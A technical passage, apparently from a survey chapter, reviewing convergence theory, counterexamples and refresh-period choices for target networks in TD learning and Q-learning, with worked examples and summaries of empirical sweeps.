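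Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, analysed target networks where TD learning is already stable, with on-policy data and linearly independent features. With decaying step sizes, they proved that a version with a softly refreshed target converges to the TD solution with probability one. They proved the same for a symmetric version, in which two sets of weights supply each other's labels. For hard refreshes they bounded the error after T cycles. If each regression stops with a mean squared error of at most ε in the weights, the expected error in the values is at most

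γ^T × (initial error) + c√ε/(1 − γ),

where c depends on the features and the data. The initial error fades by a factor γ per refresh, as in exact evaluation, but the errors from stopping each fit early accumulate up to 1/(1 − γ) times, or a hundredfold at γ = 0.99. To guarantee an error of size e, the method needs on the order of (1/e²) ln(1/e) samples, which matches the known bound for plain TD learning up to the logarithm.

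These results show that a target network does little harm when learning would converge without one, but they leave open whether it can stop divergence. Lee and He's simulations suggest a different possible benefit. On a ten-state problem with γ = 0.9, the soft-refresh version learned more slowly than TD learning at first but later reached a smaller error with less variance. Lee and He tuned both methods by trial and error on this one problem. The hard-refresh version, with 40 steps per cycle, sometimes fluctuated badly until they also reduced the step size from cycle to cycle.

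Deep reinforcement learning agents typically keep the step size constant or stop reducing it well above zero. For this case Fellows and colleagues bound how much the expected distance to the solution can change over one refresh:

new distance ≤ C × old distance + noise, with C = c^(K−1) J_TD + (1 + c^(K−1)) J_fit.

J_TD is the largest factor by which one TD step can stretch the distance, and J_fit is the same factor for a complete fit. The number c is the factor by which a gradient step shrinks the regression error in the slowest direction. As K grows, c^(K−1) vanishes and C falls to J_fit. If J_fit is below 1, some finite K therefore makes C less than 1 even when J_TD is above 1 and TD learning diverges. With λ as the smallest curvature of the regression loss, it is enough that

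K > 1 + [ln(1 − J_fit) − ln(J_TD + J_fit)] / ln(1 − αλ).

For α = 0.1, J_fit = 0.85 and J_TD = 1.5, this gives K = 28 if λ is 1 and K = 275 if λ is 0.1. Learning then converges to a region around the solution whose size depends on sampling noise. A smaller α shrinks that region, so Fellows and colleagues suggest keeping the step size constant until progress stops and only then reducing it.

The theorem covers nonlinear functions, but it requires the regression loss to have positive curvature in every direction throughout the region the parameters visit. A neural network with redundant parameters won't satisfy this. The condition on J_fit is also stricter than necessary for linear functions, because J_fit measures the worst stretch in a single refresh, not the growth over many. In Wu and colleagues' second example, J_fit is about 1.19, so the theorem gives no guarantee at any K, but learning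 converges when K is at least 4.

### Can regularisation make the complete fit stable?

Everything in this result rests on fitted evaluation being stable. Fellows and colleagues claim that an extra term in the update can always secure this. If δ(θ, θ⁻) denotes the average TD update with labels from θ⁻, their version is

μ δ(θ, θ⁻) + (1 − μ)[ δ(θ⁻, θ) − η(θ − θ⁻) ],

where μ mixes in an update with the two networks swapped and η penalises distance from the target network. When θ equals θ⁻ the expression reduces to the ordinary TD update, so the TD solution stays the same. They conclude that suitable μ and η stabilise the method whatever the environment, the data or the function class.

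The one-weight problem contradicts this conclusion. With the extra terms, a gradient step pulls w towards a new resting point with strength h instead of the plain regression's 1, and the regression converges only if h is positive. Because the update at w = w⁻ is unchanged, the multiplier for a complete fit must be 1 − (1 − ρ)/h. At ρ = 1.8 the multiplier is 1 + 0.8/h, which is above 1 for every positive h, and stopping the fit early doesn't bring it below 1. The proof contains a wrong limit, and with the limit corrected, stronger regularisation moves the multiplier towards 1 but not below it.

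The regulariser reduces overshooting. At ρ = −1.5 the multiplier is 1 − 2.5/h, so with μ = 0.5 and η = 1, which give h = 1.75, the multiplier is −0.43. In the linear case, a complete fit with a large η is nearly the same as one TD step of size 1/((1 − μ)η). Strong regularisation can therefore stabilise fitted evaluation where TD learning with small steps is already stable, which limits its usefulness against the deadly triad.

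### Why Baird's example converges

The clearest demonstration that a target network can stop off-policy divergence is the experiment by Fellows and colleagues on Baird's problem, with α = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and five random seeds per setting. The parameters diverged at K = 1 and, more slowly, at K = 5 and K = 10. They converged at K = 500 and above.

Their theorem doesn't explain this result, because eight weights on seven states leave one direction with zero curvature. The result occurs because the weights can match any seven labels exactly, so a complete fit has no projection error and is the exact Bellman backup. Every state's label is 0.99 times the old value of the seventh state, so after a complete fit all seven values equal that number, and each later refresh shrinks them by 1%.

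A partial fit needs enough steps to come close to this. While the label stays frozen, the six upper states share one error and the seventh state has another. At α = 0.01, the average update halves one combination of these two errors every 37 steps. It takes 242 steps to halve the other combination, in which the errors have opposite signs. After ten steps this slower combination has shrunk by only 3%, so the values at the refresh still contain most of the distortion that makes TD learning diverge. After 500 steps it has shrunk by 76%.

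The average updates switch from diverging to converging at about K = 77, which is consistent with the runs on either side of that value. Learning can still be slow when the updates converge. At K = 500, the refresh multiplier is about 0.989, so halving the error takes roughly 61 refreshes, or 30,500 gradient steps.

### How far the result extends

The argument for Baird's problem also holds for any over-parameterised linear function, meaning one whose feature vectors for all state–action pairs are linearly independent. This requires at least as many weights as pairs. Wu and colleagues show that the fitted update then has the same non-zero eigenvalues as γ times the policy's transition matrix, none of which exceeds γ in magnitude. Fitted evaluation therefore always converges. If there are more weights than pairs, partially fitted evaluation also converges once K is large enough, for any step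 size at which the regression itself is stable.

Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had already proved the result for partial fits in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*. They emphasise that neither a target network nor over-parameterisation is enough alone. TD learning diverges on Baird's problem, which is over-parameterised, and learning with a target network diverges at every K on the one-weight problem at ρ = 1.8.

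TD learning without a target network needs a stronger condition on the features. Wu and colleagues prove that it converges for small step sizes if the feature vectors of different state–action pairs are orthogonal, because updating one pair then does not change the other pairs' values. Baird's feature vectors are linearly independent, but they are not orthogonal because they share the eighth weight.

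Wu and colleagues correct errors in two earlier attempts to state exactly when over-parameterised TD learning converges. *Understanding and Leveraging Overparameterization in Recursive Value Estimation* (Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gave a condition that is neither necessary nor sufficient. Its proof inferred that certain eigenvalues are positive when only their real parts have to be. Che and colleagues tried to repair the condition by requiring every eigenvalue of the TD multiplier matrix to have magnitude below 1. That can never hold when there are more weights than state–action pairs, because some direction in weight space changes no value. Updates leave the error along that direction unchanged, which gives an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The correct condition constrains only the part of the weights that affects values. These errors affect only the TD learning result, and the guarantee for long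 refresh periods still holds because Wu and colleagues prove it separately.

Learning from a finite batch of transitions imposes a more practical limit. Wu and colleagues point out that over-parameterisation doesn't always guarantee convergence in this setting, even for very large K. The one-weight problem at ρ = 1.8 is an extreme case. The weight fits the only label in the data perfectly, but that label depends on a successor state that the data never include. The agent extrapolates that state's value, which is always twice the value it has just fitted, and each refresh feeds the result back into the label.

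Che and colleagues show that a batch of complete episodes satisfies their convergence condition. In such a batch, every successor state either appears as a data point or ends the episode, so regression determines its value. For action values, the batch must also contain the action a' that the evaluated policy would choose in each successor state. If that policy chooses actions that the behaviour policy never took, their values are again extrapolated, and a longer refresh period only slows how fast errors in them can grow.

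## Do the guarantees survive when the policy changes at every refresh?

In Q-learning, the evaluated policy is greedy with respect to the frozen values, so it can change at each refresh. The convergence conditions of the previous section assume a single policy, for which every refresh multiplies the error by the same matrix H. But each policy π has its own matrix H_π, so successive refreshes in Q-learning can multiply the error by different matrices. Q-learning can then diverge even if every policy would lead to convergence when held fixed.

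### Stable matrices with an unstable product

Suppose one matrix, A, turns the error (x, y) into (2y, 0), and another, B, turns it into (0, 2x):

A = [0 2; 0 0], B = [0 0; 2 0]

Applying either A or B twice gives zero, so 0 is the only eigenvalue of each. But an error of (1, 0) becomes (0, 2) under B and then (4, 0) under A. The product AB therefore has an eigenvalue of 4, and alternating the matrices quadruples this error every two refreshes.

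Greedy policies don't switch in an arbitrary order, so this product alone doesn't show that Q-learning can diverge in this way. A problem with two weights does. The data contain two state–action pairs in equal numbers, with values x and y, and all rewards are zero. The x pair leads to a state with two actions, whose discounted values are −0.4x − 0.9y and −1.8x − 0.9y. The y pair leads to a state with one action, whose discounted value is x. A complete fit to the frozen labels therefore gives

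x ← max(−0.4x, −1.8x) − 0.9y, y ← x.

If the policy always takes the −0.4 action, or always takes the −1.8 action, the refresh matrix has two eigenvalues of magnitude 0.95 and the error shrinks to zero. The greedy policy takes the −0.4 action when x is positive and the −1.8 action when x is negative. Starting from x = 1 and y = −1, successive refreshes give x = 0.5, −1.1, 1.53, 0.38, −1.53, 2.41, 0.41, −2.33 and 3.83. The policy settles into a cycle of three refreshes, two with the −0.4 action and one with the −1.8 action, and each cycle multiplies the error by about 1.6. After 30 refreshes, x is about 100 times its starting value.

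Without a target network, Q-learning converges on this problem when the steps are small, because x² + 0.9y² shrinks at every step whichever action is greedy. With α = 0.1, Q-learning converges at K = 1 and diverges at K = 100, so the long refresh period causes the divergence here.

### One matrix per refresh

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives conditions under which this cannot happen. It analyzes linear Q-learning with a constant step size, linearly independent features and data that include every state–action pair. The analysis uses average updates, without sampling noise. As K grows, the method approaches projected value iteration, which is fitted iteration with a maximum in the labels.

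The maximum makes the update nonlinear, but the error still follows a linear rule at each refresh. Let θ* be the solution, and in some next state let a be the greedy action under the frozen weights θ⁻ and a* the greedy action under θ*. The difference between the two maxima is at most the difference between the two value functions at a, and at least their difference at a*. Some random choice between a and a* therefore reproduces it exactly. Making this choice in every state defines a policy μ, and the error after K steps is H_μ times the error before them, where

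H_μ = R_μ + (I − αΣ_cov)^K (I − R_μ).

This is the fixed-policy formula with R computed for μ. Because the labels stay frozen, μ is fixed throughout the cycle, but it may change at the next refresh.

Lee bounds the error over many refreshes using the joint spectral radius of the family of matrices. Over n refreshes, the worst growth per refresh is the nth root of the most that any product of n matrices from the family, in any order and with repeats, can stretch a vector. The joint spectral radius is the limit of this growth as n increases. For a single matrix it equals the largest eigenvalue magnitude. For A and B it is 2, and for the two policies in the x and y problem it is at least 1.17. A radius below 1 means that every sequence of matrices shrinks the error exponentially. Equivalently, there is one measure of distance in which every matrix in the family is a contraction.

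Lee's main result requires the step size to be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σ_cov, as ordinary regression does. If the family for projected value iteration also has a joint spectral radius below 1, Q-learning converges from every starting point for all sufficiently long hard refresh periods and for all sufficiently small positive soft rates τ. Small soft rates work because the labels move slowly enough for the online network to keep its fit nearly complete. The limit is the exact projected solution, the weights that the fit returns when those same weights supply the labels.

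The theorem proves that a long enough period exists but gives no usable number for it. It also doesn't rank the periods between ordinary Q-learning and projected value iteration. Each of these two methods can be stable or unstable, in all four combinations, and Lee points out that an intermediate period may behave differently from both. This can happen even with a fixed policy, as in the one-weight problem of the previous section. With ρ = −1.5 and α = 1.6, the refresh multiplier is −3 at K = 1, −0.6 at K = 2, −2.04 at K = 3 and −1.18 at K = 4, and it tends to −1.5 as K grows, so learning converges only at K = 2. With a table and a step size of at most 1, by contrast, a longer period always shrinks the error more per refresh.

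With soft refreshes, stability can depend on whether the target network moves before or after the online update. If it moves after, τ = 1 reproduces ordinary Q-learning, so when Q-learning is stable by Lee's test, values of τ near 1 are also stable. If it moves before, it copies the old online weights and the labels stay one step behind even at τ = 1, so the stability of Q-learning no longer guarantees that the soft-refresh version is stable.

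*Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) averages the refresh maps for all periods instead of choosing a single period. Period K has weight (1 − λ)λ^(K−1), so the average period is 1/(1 − λ). The method is ordinary Q-learning at λ = 0 and becomes projected value iteration as λ approaches 1. The solution is the same for every λ. The method is stable for small λ if Q-learning is stable, and for λ near 1 if projected value iteration is stable, again with no guarantee for values in between.

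### A radius above one is not a proof of divergence

The joint spectral radius describes the worst sequence of policies, which the greedy rule may never produce. Suppose the data contain one pair with value w, all rewards are zero, and the next state offers two actions with discounted values 0.5w and −1.5w. The family contains the multipliers 0.5 and −1.5, so its joint spectral radius is 1.5. When w is positive, the greedy action has value 0.5w, so a complete fit halves w. When w is negative, the greedy action has value −1.5w, so w becomes positive after one fit and halves at each later refresh. Every run therefore converges to zero, although always taking the second action would make w diverge.

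A radius above 1 therefore fails the test for convergence, as Lee stresses. The test also takes a lot of computation, because the family has one matrix for each deterministic policy, and a problem with ten states and four actions already has about a million. So I would read the theorem as an explanation of how a target network can stabilise Q-learning, rather than as a way to choose K for a real agent.

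### When the projected equation has no solution

Lee's condition guarantees that the projected equation has exactly one solution. Without it there may be none, as an example in Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, shows. There are two states and two actions, and action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 to state 2. The function has one weight θ. In state 1 the actions have the values θ and 2θ, and in state 2 they have the values 2θ and 4θ. The rewards are 1 and 2 in state 1, and 2 and 4 in state 2. All four pairs are equally common in the data, and a complete fit gives

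θ ← 1 + 1.2γθ if θ ≥ 0, θ ← 1 + 0.6γθ if θ < 0.

When γ is above 5/6, no θ satisfies this equation. At γ = 0.9, a positive θ grows by at least 8% at every refresh and a negative θ rises until it is positive, so hard refreshes do not prevent divergence. Chen and colleagues simulated Q-learning on this problem with and without a target network, and it diverged in both cases.

The remedy is to truncate the frozen values before using them in a label. For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm caps every estimate at ±1/(1 − γ), the largest size a true value can have. This bounds the labels and therefore the fits. In the example the largest reward is 4, so the limit at γ = 0.9 is 40. Repeated complete fits then settle at θ ≈ 12.3. The resulting values are poor, since they put action 1 in state 1 at about 12.3 when its true value is 35.2. But the greedy policy always takes action 2, which is optimal.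 In the simulations, truncation also led to a positive weight and this optimal policy.

DQN truncates a different quantity, the TD error. This limits the size of each update but not the labels, so it slows the growth of the values without bounding them.

Chen and colleagues prove that after T refreshes the expected largest error, compared with Q* itself, is at most

γ^T × (initial error) + (error from unfinished fits) + (sampling noise) + E_approx/(1 − γ).

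A larger K reduces the second term, and a smaller step size reduces the third. E_approx is the largest error that projection and truncation can introduce into the Bellman backup of any function in the class that stays within the limit. The truncated estimates are never off by more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if E_approx is below 2. The bound also requires a very small step size, at most λ_min(1 − γ)²/130, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_cov. For γ = 0.99 and λ_min = 0.01, that is about 8 × 10⁻⁹.

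The bound does not guarantee that the weights converge. The truncated equation always has at least one solution, but Chen and colleagues leave open whether it has only one and whether the algorithm converges to it. When the values are stored in a table, E_approx is zero and the estimates approach Q*, provided the step size shrinks as the fits grow longer.

### Ridge regularisation changes the answer

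Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, obtain convergence to a single point by adding a ridge penalty, which pulls the online weights towards zero by αηθ at every step. The penalty makes the fitted weights less sensitive to the labels. With a large enough η, every complete fit is a contraction on the weights, whichever policy is greedy, so policy switches don't prevent convergence. Soft refreshes update the target network at a rate that decays faster than the online step size. Two projections keep the weights inside large balls, so that the target network cannot move too quickly.

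The theorem for Q-learning allows the behaviour policy to depend on the target network's current values, which is unusual. The policy must change smoothly with those values, as a softmax policy does, and must keep visiting every state–action pair. The data don't have to resemble data the greedy policy would collect.

However, the penalty changes the solution. In the fixed-policy notation, the limit solves (A + ηI)θ = b instead of Aθ = b, with A and b computed for the final policies. Chen and colleagues show that, for a table with N equally sampled pairs, the penalty divides both the rewards and the discount factor by 1 + ηN. Smaller rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but a smaller discount factor can change it. With N = 1,000 and η = 0.001, an agent with γ = 0.99 learns as if γ were 0.495, which shortens its horizon from about 100 steps to 2.

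The proof can require a much larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues' fixed-policy theorem requires the norm of the feature matrix to be below a limit of at most 2√η/γ. In the same table with γ = 0.99, this forces the divisor above 246, leaving an effective discount factor of about 0.004. Rescaling the features doesn't help, because the smallest permitted η scales with them.

This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. On Baird's problem, Zhang and colleagues' target-network algorithms converged even without the penalty (η = 0), both for a fixed policy and for Q-learning, while the versions without a target network diverged even with a mild penalty. These runs used constant learning rates and no projections, so the algorithm they tested was simpler than the one in the theorem. The paper left open whether a target network is enough without the penalty. Chen and colleagues' example with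 one weight shows that, in general, it is not.

### Features that can fit every label

As with evaluation, Baird's problem is a favourable case for Q-learning because a complete fit has no projection error. Chen and colleagues simulated a version with 14 independent features for its 14 state–action pairs. Q-learning diverged without a target network and converged with one.

Che and colleagues extend their result on over-parameterised evaluation to Q-learning on a fixed batch, under similar conditions. The weights can again match every label, so the remaining risk is extrapolation to next states. When learning starts from zero weights, the function's value for a successor action is a weighted sum of its values at the pairs in the batch. Suppose the absolute values of the coefficients in this sum add up to at most 1 for every action available in every successor state. If two value functions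 then differ by at most ε on the batch, they differ by at most ε at every successor action, so their maxima also differ by at most ε and their labels by at most γε. The bound holds for every policy, so the error shrinks however often the greedy policy changes.

The x and y problem violates this condition. Its labels also fit exactly, but the absolute values of the coefficients sum to 1.3/γ for one action and 2.7/γ for the other. In Q-learning, the greedy policy may pick any successor action, so a batch that lacks some actions can satisfy the condition for evaluation but violate it for control.

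| Work | Main assumptions | Change to Q-learning with a target network | Where it converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, on hard and soft refreshes | Average updates, data on every pair, joint spectral radius of projected value iteration below 1 | None | The exact projected solution |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small feature norm, behaviour policy that varies smoothly and visits every pair, slow target network | Ridge penalty and two projections | A regularised solution, biased even with a table |
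| Chen and colleagues | Fixed behaviour policy that tries every action, very small step size | Truncated values in the labels | Within an error bound around Q*, with no proof of a single limit |
| Che and colleagues | Fixed batch, more features than pairs, limited extrapolation to successors | None | A solution of the Bellman equation on the batch |

### What a deep Q-learning agent adds

All four analyses use linear functions. For a neural network, the regression within a cycle is no longer convex, and Chen and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to extending their proof. Gradient descent might stop at a poor fit, and no theorem bounds how far that fit is from the best one. They note that an earlier theory of DQN avoids the problem by assuming an oracle that always finds the best fit. Fellows and colleagues allow nonlinear functions, but only when evaluating a fixed policy and under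 the curvature condition described in the previous section.

Adam adds another difficulty because it rescales each parameter's step using past gradients, so the matrix I − αΣ_cov in Lee's formula changes from step to step and depends on the whole training history. If the linear fit ran to completion, this difference would not affect the result, but agents usually refresh the target network long before then.

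With a replay buffer, the data change as well as the policy. Both Σ_cov and R depend on how often each pair appears in the buffer, so a guarantee like Lee's would require a joint spectral radius below 1 across every policy combined with every mixture of data the buffer might hold, a much larger family than the one in the theorem.

DQN usually takes the action with the highest value under the online network, so a tiny shift in two nearly equal values can abruptly change the behaviour policy. Zhang and colleagues come closest to covering this setting, but their analysis requires a policy that changes smoothly and depends on the slower target network. No theorem here covers a neural network that trains with Adam on replayed data while its current values determine which data it collects next.

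## How often should the target be refreshed?

A refresh period K that avoids divergence can still be a poor choice. Refreshing rarely slows learning, but refreshing often makes each application of the Bellman operator less accurate. The best K balances these two effects and changes during training.

### The cost in speed

The one-weight problem illustrates the first drawback. With ρ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, learning converges for every K, and the refresh multiplier is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^K.

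| K | Factor on the error per refresh | Factor per gradient step | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.935 | 0.993 | 103 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.999 | 658 |

At K = 100 most of the cycle is wasted, because the regression is nearly complete after 40 steps.

A longer refresh period K helps when the labels are noisy. Suppose random rewards give each label an error with a standard deviation of 1. At K = 1, w eventually fluctuates around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.71. Measured at each refresh, this falls to 0.61 at K = 10 and 0.53 at K = 100. Longer periods do not reduce it further because, with a constant step size of 0.1, w depends mostly on the last ten or twenty labels, however many the cycle contains.

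To use every label in a long cycle, the learner has to shrink the step size during the cycle. If the kth step of each cycle has size 1/k, w ends the cycle at the plain average of that cycle's K labels. The fluctuation is then about 2.3/√K, which is 0.23 at K = 100 and 0.07 at K = 1,000.

TD learning without a frozen target can also trade speed for lower fluctuation. With α = 0.001, its fluctuation is also 0.07, and it halves the error in about 6,900 steps, compared with 6,600 for K = 1,000 with averaging. So when TD learning is stable, a long refresh period has roughly the same effect as a small step size.

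### How accurate each backup has to be

Weissmann and colleagues worked out the balance for Q-learning with a table. Let E(n) be the largest error in the table at the start of cycle n, and η(n) the expected largest gap between the table at the end of the cycle and the exact Bellman backup it was approximating. The Bellman operator contracts, so the exact backup is within γE(n) of Q*. Adding the two distances gives, on average,

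E(n+1) ≤ γE(n) + η(n).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the backup error η is 0.5. If the table is off by 10, the next table is off by at most 9.5, nearly as good as the 9 that an exact backup would guarantee. If the table is off by 1, the next could be off by as much as 1.4, so the backup may undo earlier progress. The bound stops falling at η/(1 − γ), which is 5 here. Backups can therefore be rough early in training but need to be accurate near the solution.

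The backup error depends on K. Weissmann and colleagues let the step size start at 1 in every cycle and then decay in proportion to 1/k, and they assume that each step samples every state–action pair with probability at least ξ. They prove that

η(n) ≤ (√c₁ E(n) + √c₂)/√K.

The c₁ term comes from the current error in the table, and the c₂ term mostly from random rewards and next states. Both constants grow as 1/ξ² or faster when ξ is small. The agent needs four times as many steps per cycle to halve the backup error.

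If K is large enough, the c₁ term only weakens the contraction, from γ to a factor μ. Weissmann and colleagues choose μ = (1 + γ)/2, halfway between γ and 1. The recursion becomes

E(n+1) ≤ μE(n) + √(c₂/K),

and with a fixed K the bound levels off at √(c₂/K)/(1 − μ).

### A period that grows

The best schedule minimises the total number of steps needed to bring the expected error below ε, allowing each cycle its own K. An error made j refreshes before the end of training is multiplied by μ^j by the end, so earlier errors matter less. The marginal benefit of an extra step in a cycle is proportional to μ^j K^(−3/2), because the derivative of 1/√K is proportional to K^(−3/2). At the optimum this benefit is equal in every cycle, so K must be proportional to μ^(2j/3). K therefore grows by a factor of μ^(−2/3) at each refresh.

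For γ = 0.9, μ is 0.95 and K grows by about 3.5% per refresh, so it doubles about every 20 refreshes. The paper's pseudocode instead multiplies K by γ^(−2/3) at each refresh, so K grows by 7.3% and doubles about every 10 refreshes.

The bounds on the total number of samples are, up to constants:

| Schedule | Samples needed for an expected error of ε |
|---|---|
| Best fixed period | log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (ξ²(1 − γ)⁵ε²) |
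| Growing period | 1 / (ξ²(1 − γ)⁵ε²) |

Growing the period removes the logarithm, but the saving is modest. With γ = 0.9 and an initial error of 10, the formulas imply that a fixed period requires about 1.7 times as much training as a growing one for ε = 0.1, and 2.3 times as much for ε = 0.01. For ε = 0.1, training takes 104 refreshes, and the last cycle of the growing schedule is about 34 times as long as the first.

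Growth in K also matters for convergence. Weissmann and colleagues prove that the table converges to Q* with probability one if the sum of 1/√K over all cycles is finite. Geometric growth satisfies this condition, but constant K and linear growth do not.

Lee and He (2020) had already analysed the fixed-period version with a table in *Periodic Q-Learning*, and concluded that it needs fewer samples than standard Q-learning to find a near-optimal policy. They based this on a comparison of upper bounds, which does not establish that freezing the target speeds up learning, and freezing it does not speed up learning in the one-weight problem. The bounds are also very loose. Lee and He's result, as restated by Weissmann and colleagues, requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ samples for 52 state–action pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

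That bound grows with the cube of the number of pairs, and the newer one with the square. *A Note on Target Q-learning For Solving Finite MDPs* (2022) had already given a quadratic bound for a learner that can sample any pair on request, and a linear bound when that learner updates the pairs one after another. Uniform random sampling gives every pair about the same number of updates, so the extra factor in the quadratic bounds probably comes from loose proofs.

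### Tests on a grid and a lander

Weissmann and colleagues tested the schedule on a 4 × 4 grid with 52 state–action pairs, sampled uniformly. The grid has a goal with an average reward of 1, "bomb" cells with a reward of −3, and a region where rewards are either −2.1 or 2.0 with equal probability. The average reward in this region is slightly lower than in the ordinary cells, but a learner that happens to get a few high rewards there will overestimate it. They compared fixed periods of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 with growing periods that started from the same values, using 50 random seeds.

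At γ = 0.7, the error fell quickly and then stalled with short fixed periods, fell slowly with long ones, and reached a low level with all the growing schedules. At γ = 0.9, the only fixed period that brought the largest error down to about 0.1 was K = 100,000, and the growing schedules ended lower. At γ = 0.95, a growing schedule that started at 1,000 still left a substantial error, so the starting value matters when the contraction is weak.

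The experiment changes the step size along with K, because the step size is 1/(1 + k/104) and restarts at every refresh. It never falls below 0.09 at K = 1,000 but reaches 0.001 at K = 100,000. At K = 1 it is always 1, so each update overwrites the old entry with a single noisy label. Some of the stalling at short periods must therefore come from large steps. Ordinary Q-learning with a step size that decays over the whole of training would be a fairer comparison, as the one-weight problem suggests.

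They also trained DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent and, as before, restarted the learning rate at each refresh, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 within each cycle. With fixed periods, the results depended heavily on K. Some short periods failed entirely, medium ones learned quickly and then levelled off, and long ones learned slowly but succeeded. Growing the period let runs that started with a short K succeed and did not harm those that started with a long one.

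The theory is a poor guide to choosing K. For the grid at γ = 0.7, the proof applies only with at least 1.65 million steps per cycle, yet growing schedules that started at 1,000 steps worked. The proof also covers only tables and plain gradient descent, and its sampling assumption suits a simulator that can start in any state better than an agent that can act only in its current one. In their ICML 2026 slides, Weissmann and colleagues call preliminary experiments with Adam promising but give no numbers.

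### What sweeps in deep agents show

One early study, by Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, isolated the speed of the target from sampling noise. They used eight small problems for which they could compute exact Bellman backups, and fitted a neural network to a mixture of the new backup and the old values,

τTQ + (1 − τ)Q.

Even with perfect fits, this mixture contracts only by a factor of 1 − τ + τγ per round, which is 0.999 at γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the full backup. In most cases the full backup learned fastest and ended with the best performance. Only the two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer, did slightly better with slower targets such as τ = 0.1.

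Because the backups were exact, a slow target had no label noise to average out, so this design measures the drawbacks of slow updates but not their main benefit. The result still weakens the idea that a moving target is harmful in itself. Values also diverged in only 0.9% of the study's experiments with function approximation.

The sweep by Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019) in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* had sampling noise. They trained DQN-style agents on mountain car, where an underpowered car must build up momentum to escape a valley. The agents used 20-step targets, which add up 20 observed rewards before bootstrapping. The table gives the average return per episode over 500 episodes and 100 runs for five of their six methods. Values closer to zero are better.

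| Method | K = 500 | K = 1,000 | K = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −152 | −154 | −161 |
| Sarsa | −159 | −157 | −167 |
| Q(σ), σ = 0.5 | −164 | −197 | −258 |
| Retrace | −193 | −236 | −311 |
| Tree Backup | −194 | −243 | −339 |

Quadrupling the refresh period K made the return about 6% worse for Q-learning but 75% worse for Tree Backup. The Q-learning and Sarsa targets use the frozen network once, at the end of the 20 steps. Tree Backup and Retrace use it at every step, and Q(σ) mixes Sarsa with Tree Backup. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton had predicted this pattern from preliminary runs, reasoning that an out-of-date frozen network does more harm to methods that rely on it more. For Tree Backup, Retrace and Q(σ), the shortest period tested worked best, so their best K may be lower still.

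Newer sweeps cover wider ranges of the refresh interval K. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) trained DQN with five seeds on four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games. They scored performance by the normalised area under the learning curve, where 0 matches a random agent and 1 means peak performance from the start. Raising K from the default of 1,000 to 10,000 reduced the mean score by 23%, from 0.292 to 0.226.

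For soft refreshes, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports a sweep of nine values of τ from 0.0005 to 0.2, which correspond to target time constants of about 2,000 down to 5 steps. Moving τ a factor of ten away from its best value made data efficiency only 19% worse. The sweep also found no strong relationship between τ and the TD error. In both studies, a tenfold error in the refresh setting reduced performance by about a fifth, though the measures differ. This suggests that a rough search over K or τ is enough when the rest of the agent is well tuned.

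The trade-off also appears in a problem with no agent. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) describes models that predict the time until an event and bootstrap from their own later predictions. Models were fitted to 30 random training sets for each τ. The standard deviation of the ranking score at 100 steps, the longest horizon for which the paper quotes it, fell from 0.044 without a delayed target to 0.003 at τ = 0.1. Variability rose again at τ = 0.05 and below, and τ = 0.01 gave the worst prediction errors at every horizon because information spread too slowly for the training budget. No policy changes here, so the U-shaped curve must come from value estimation alone.

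The evidence on hard versus soft refreshes is thin. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no meaningful difference on one Atari game with five seeds. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) favours hard refreshes for a discrete-action version of soft actor-critic, but only in an implementation remark that reports no measured difference.

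*Adam on Local Time* (2024) shows how hard it is to compare hard and soft refreshes fairly. Its DQN experiment on ten Atari games replaced a hard refresh every K = 250 steps with a soft refresh at τ = 0.02, chosen so that the old target parameters would have almost no weight after 250 steps. But the average age of the label parameters is 49 steps at τ = 0.02 and about 125 at K = 250. Matching the average age would need τ of about 0.008. The soft refresh did better with plain Adam but worse with an Adam variant designed around hard refreshes. A difference between hard-refresh and soft-refresh agents could therefore come from the age of the label parameters or from the optimiser.

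### What the best period depends on

A smaller learning rate needs a proportionally longer cycle to reach the same fit, so a sweep of K at a single learning rate shows the best K only for that rate. In the Atari experiment with τ = 0.02, the best learning rate was also lower than with hard refreshes.

The number of gradient steps per environment step matters too, because some papers measure the refresh period in environment steps and others in gradient steps. If an agent takes one gradient step for every four environment steps, a period of 8,000 environment steps is only 2,000 gradient steps. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* explicitly counts gradient steps of the value network.

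Some agents raise this ratio above one to train more on each new transition. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) uses 2, 4, 8 and 16 gradient steps per environment step in soft actor-critic, with τ = 0.005 throughout. The target's time constant is therefore fixed at 200 gradient steps, which equals 100 environment steps at the lowest ratio and 12.5 at the highest. The sweep changes both how much the agent trains on each transition and how quickly the target moves relative to new data. An experiment would have to vary τ and the ratio independently to separate these effects.

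A high ratio of gradient steps to environment steps also makes a long period less useful. The 1/√K rule of Weissmann and colleagues assumes a fresh transition at every gradient step. At 16 gradient steps per environment step, a cycle of 8,000 gradient steps collects only 500 new transitions and otherwise reuses old data. The fit then approaches the average of the stored labels, and any error in that average remains however long the cycle lasts.

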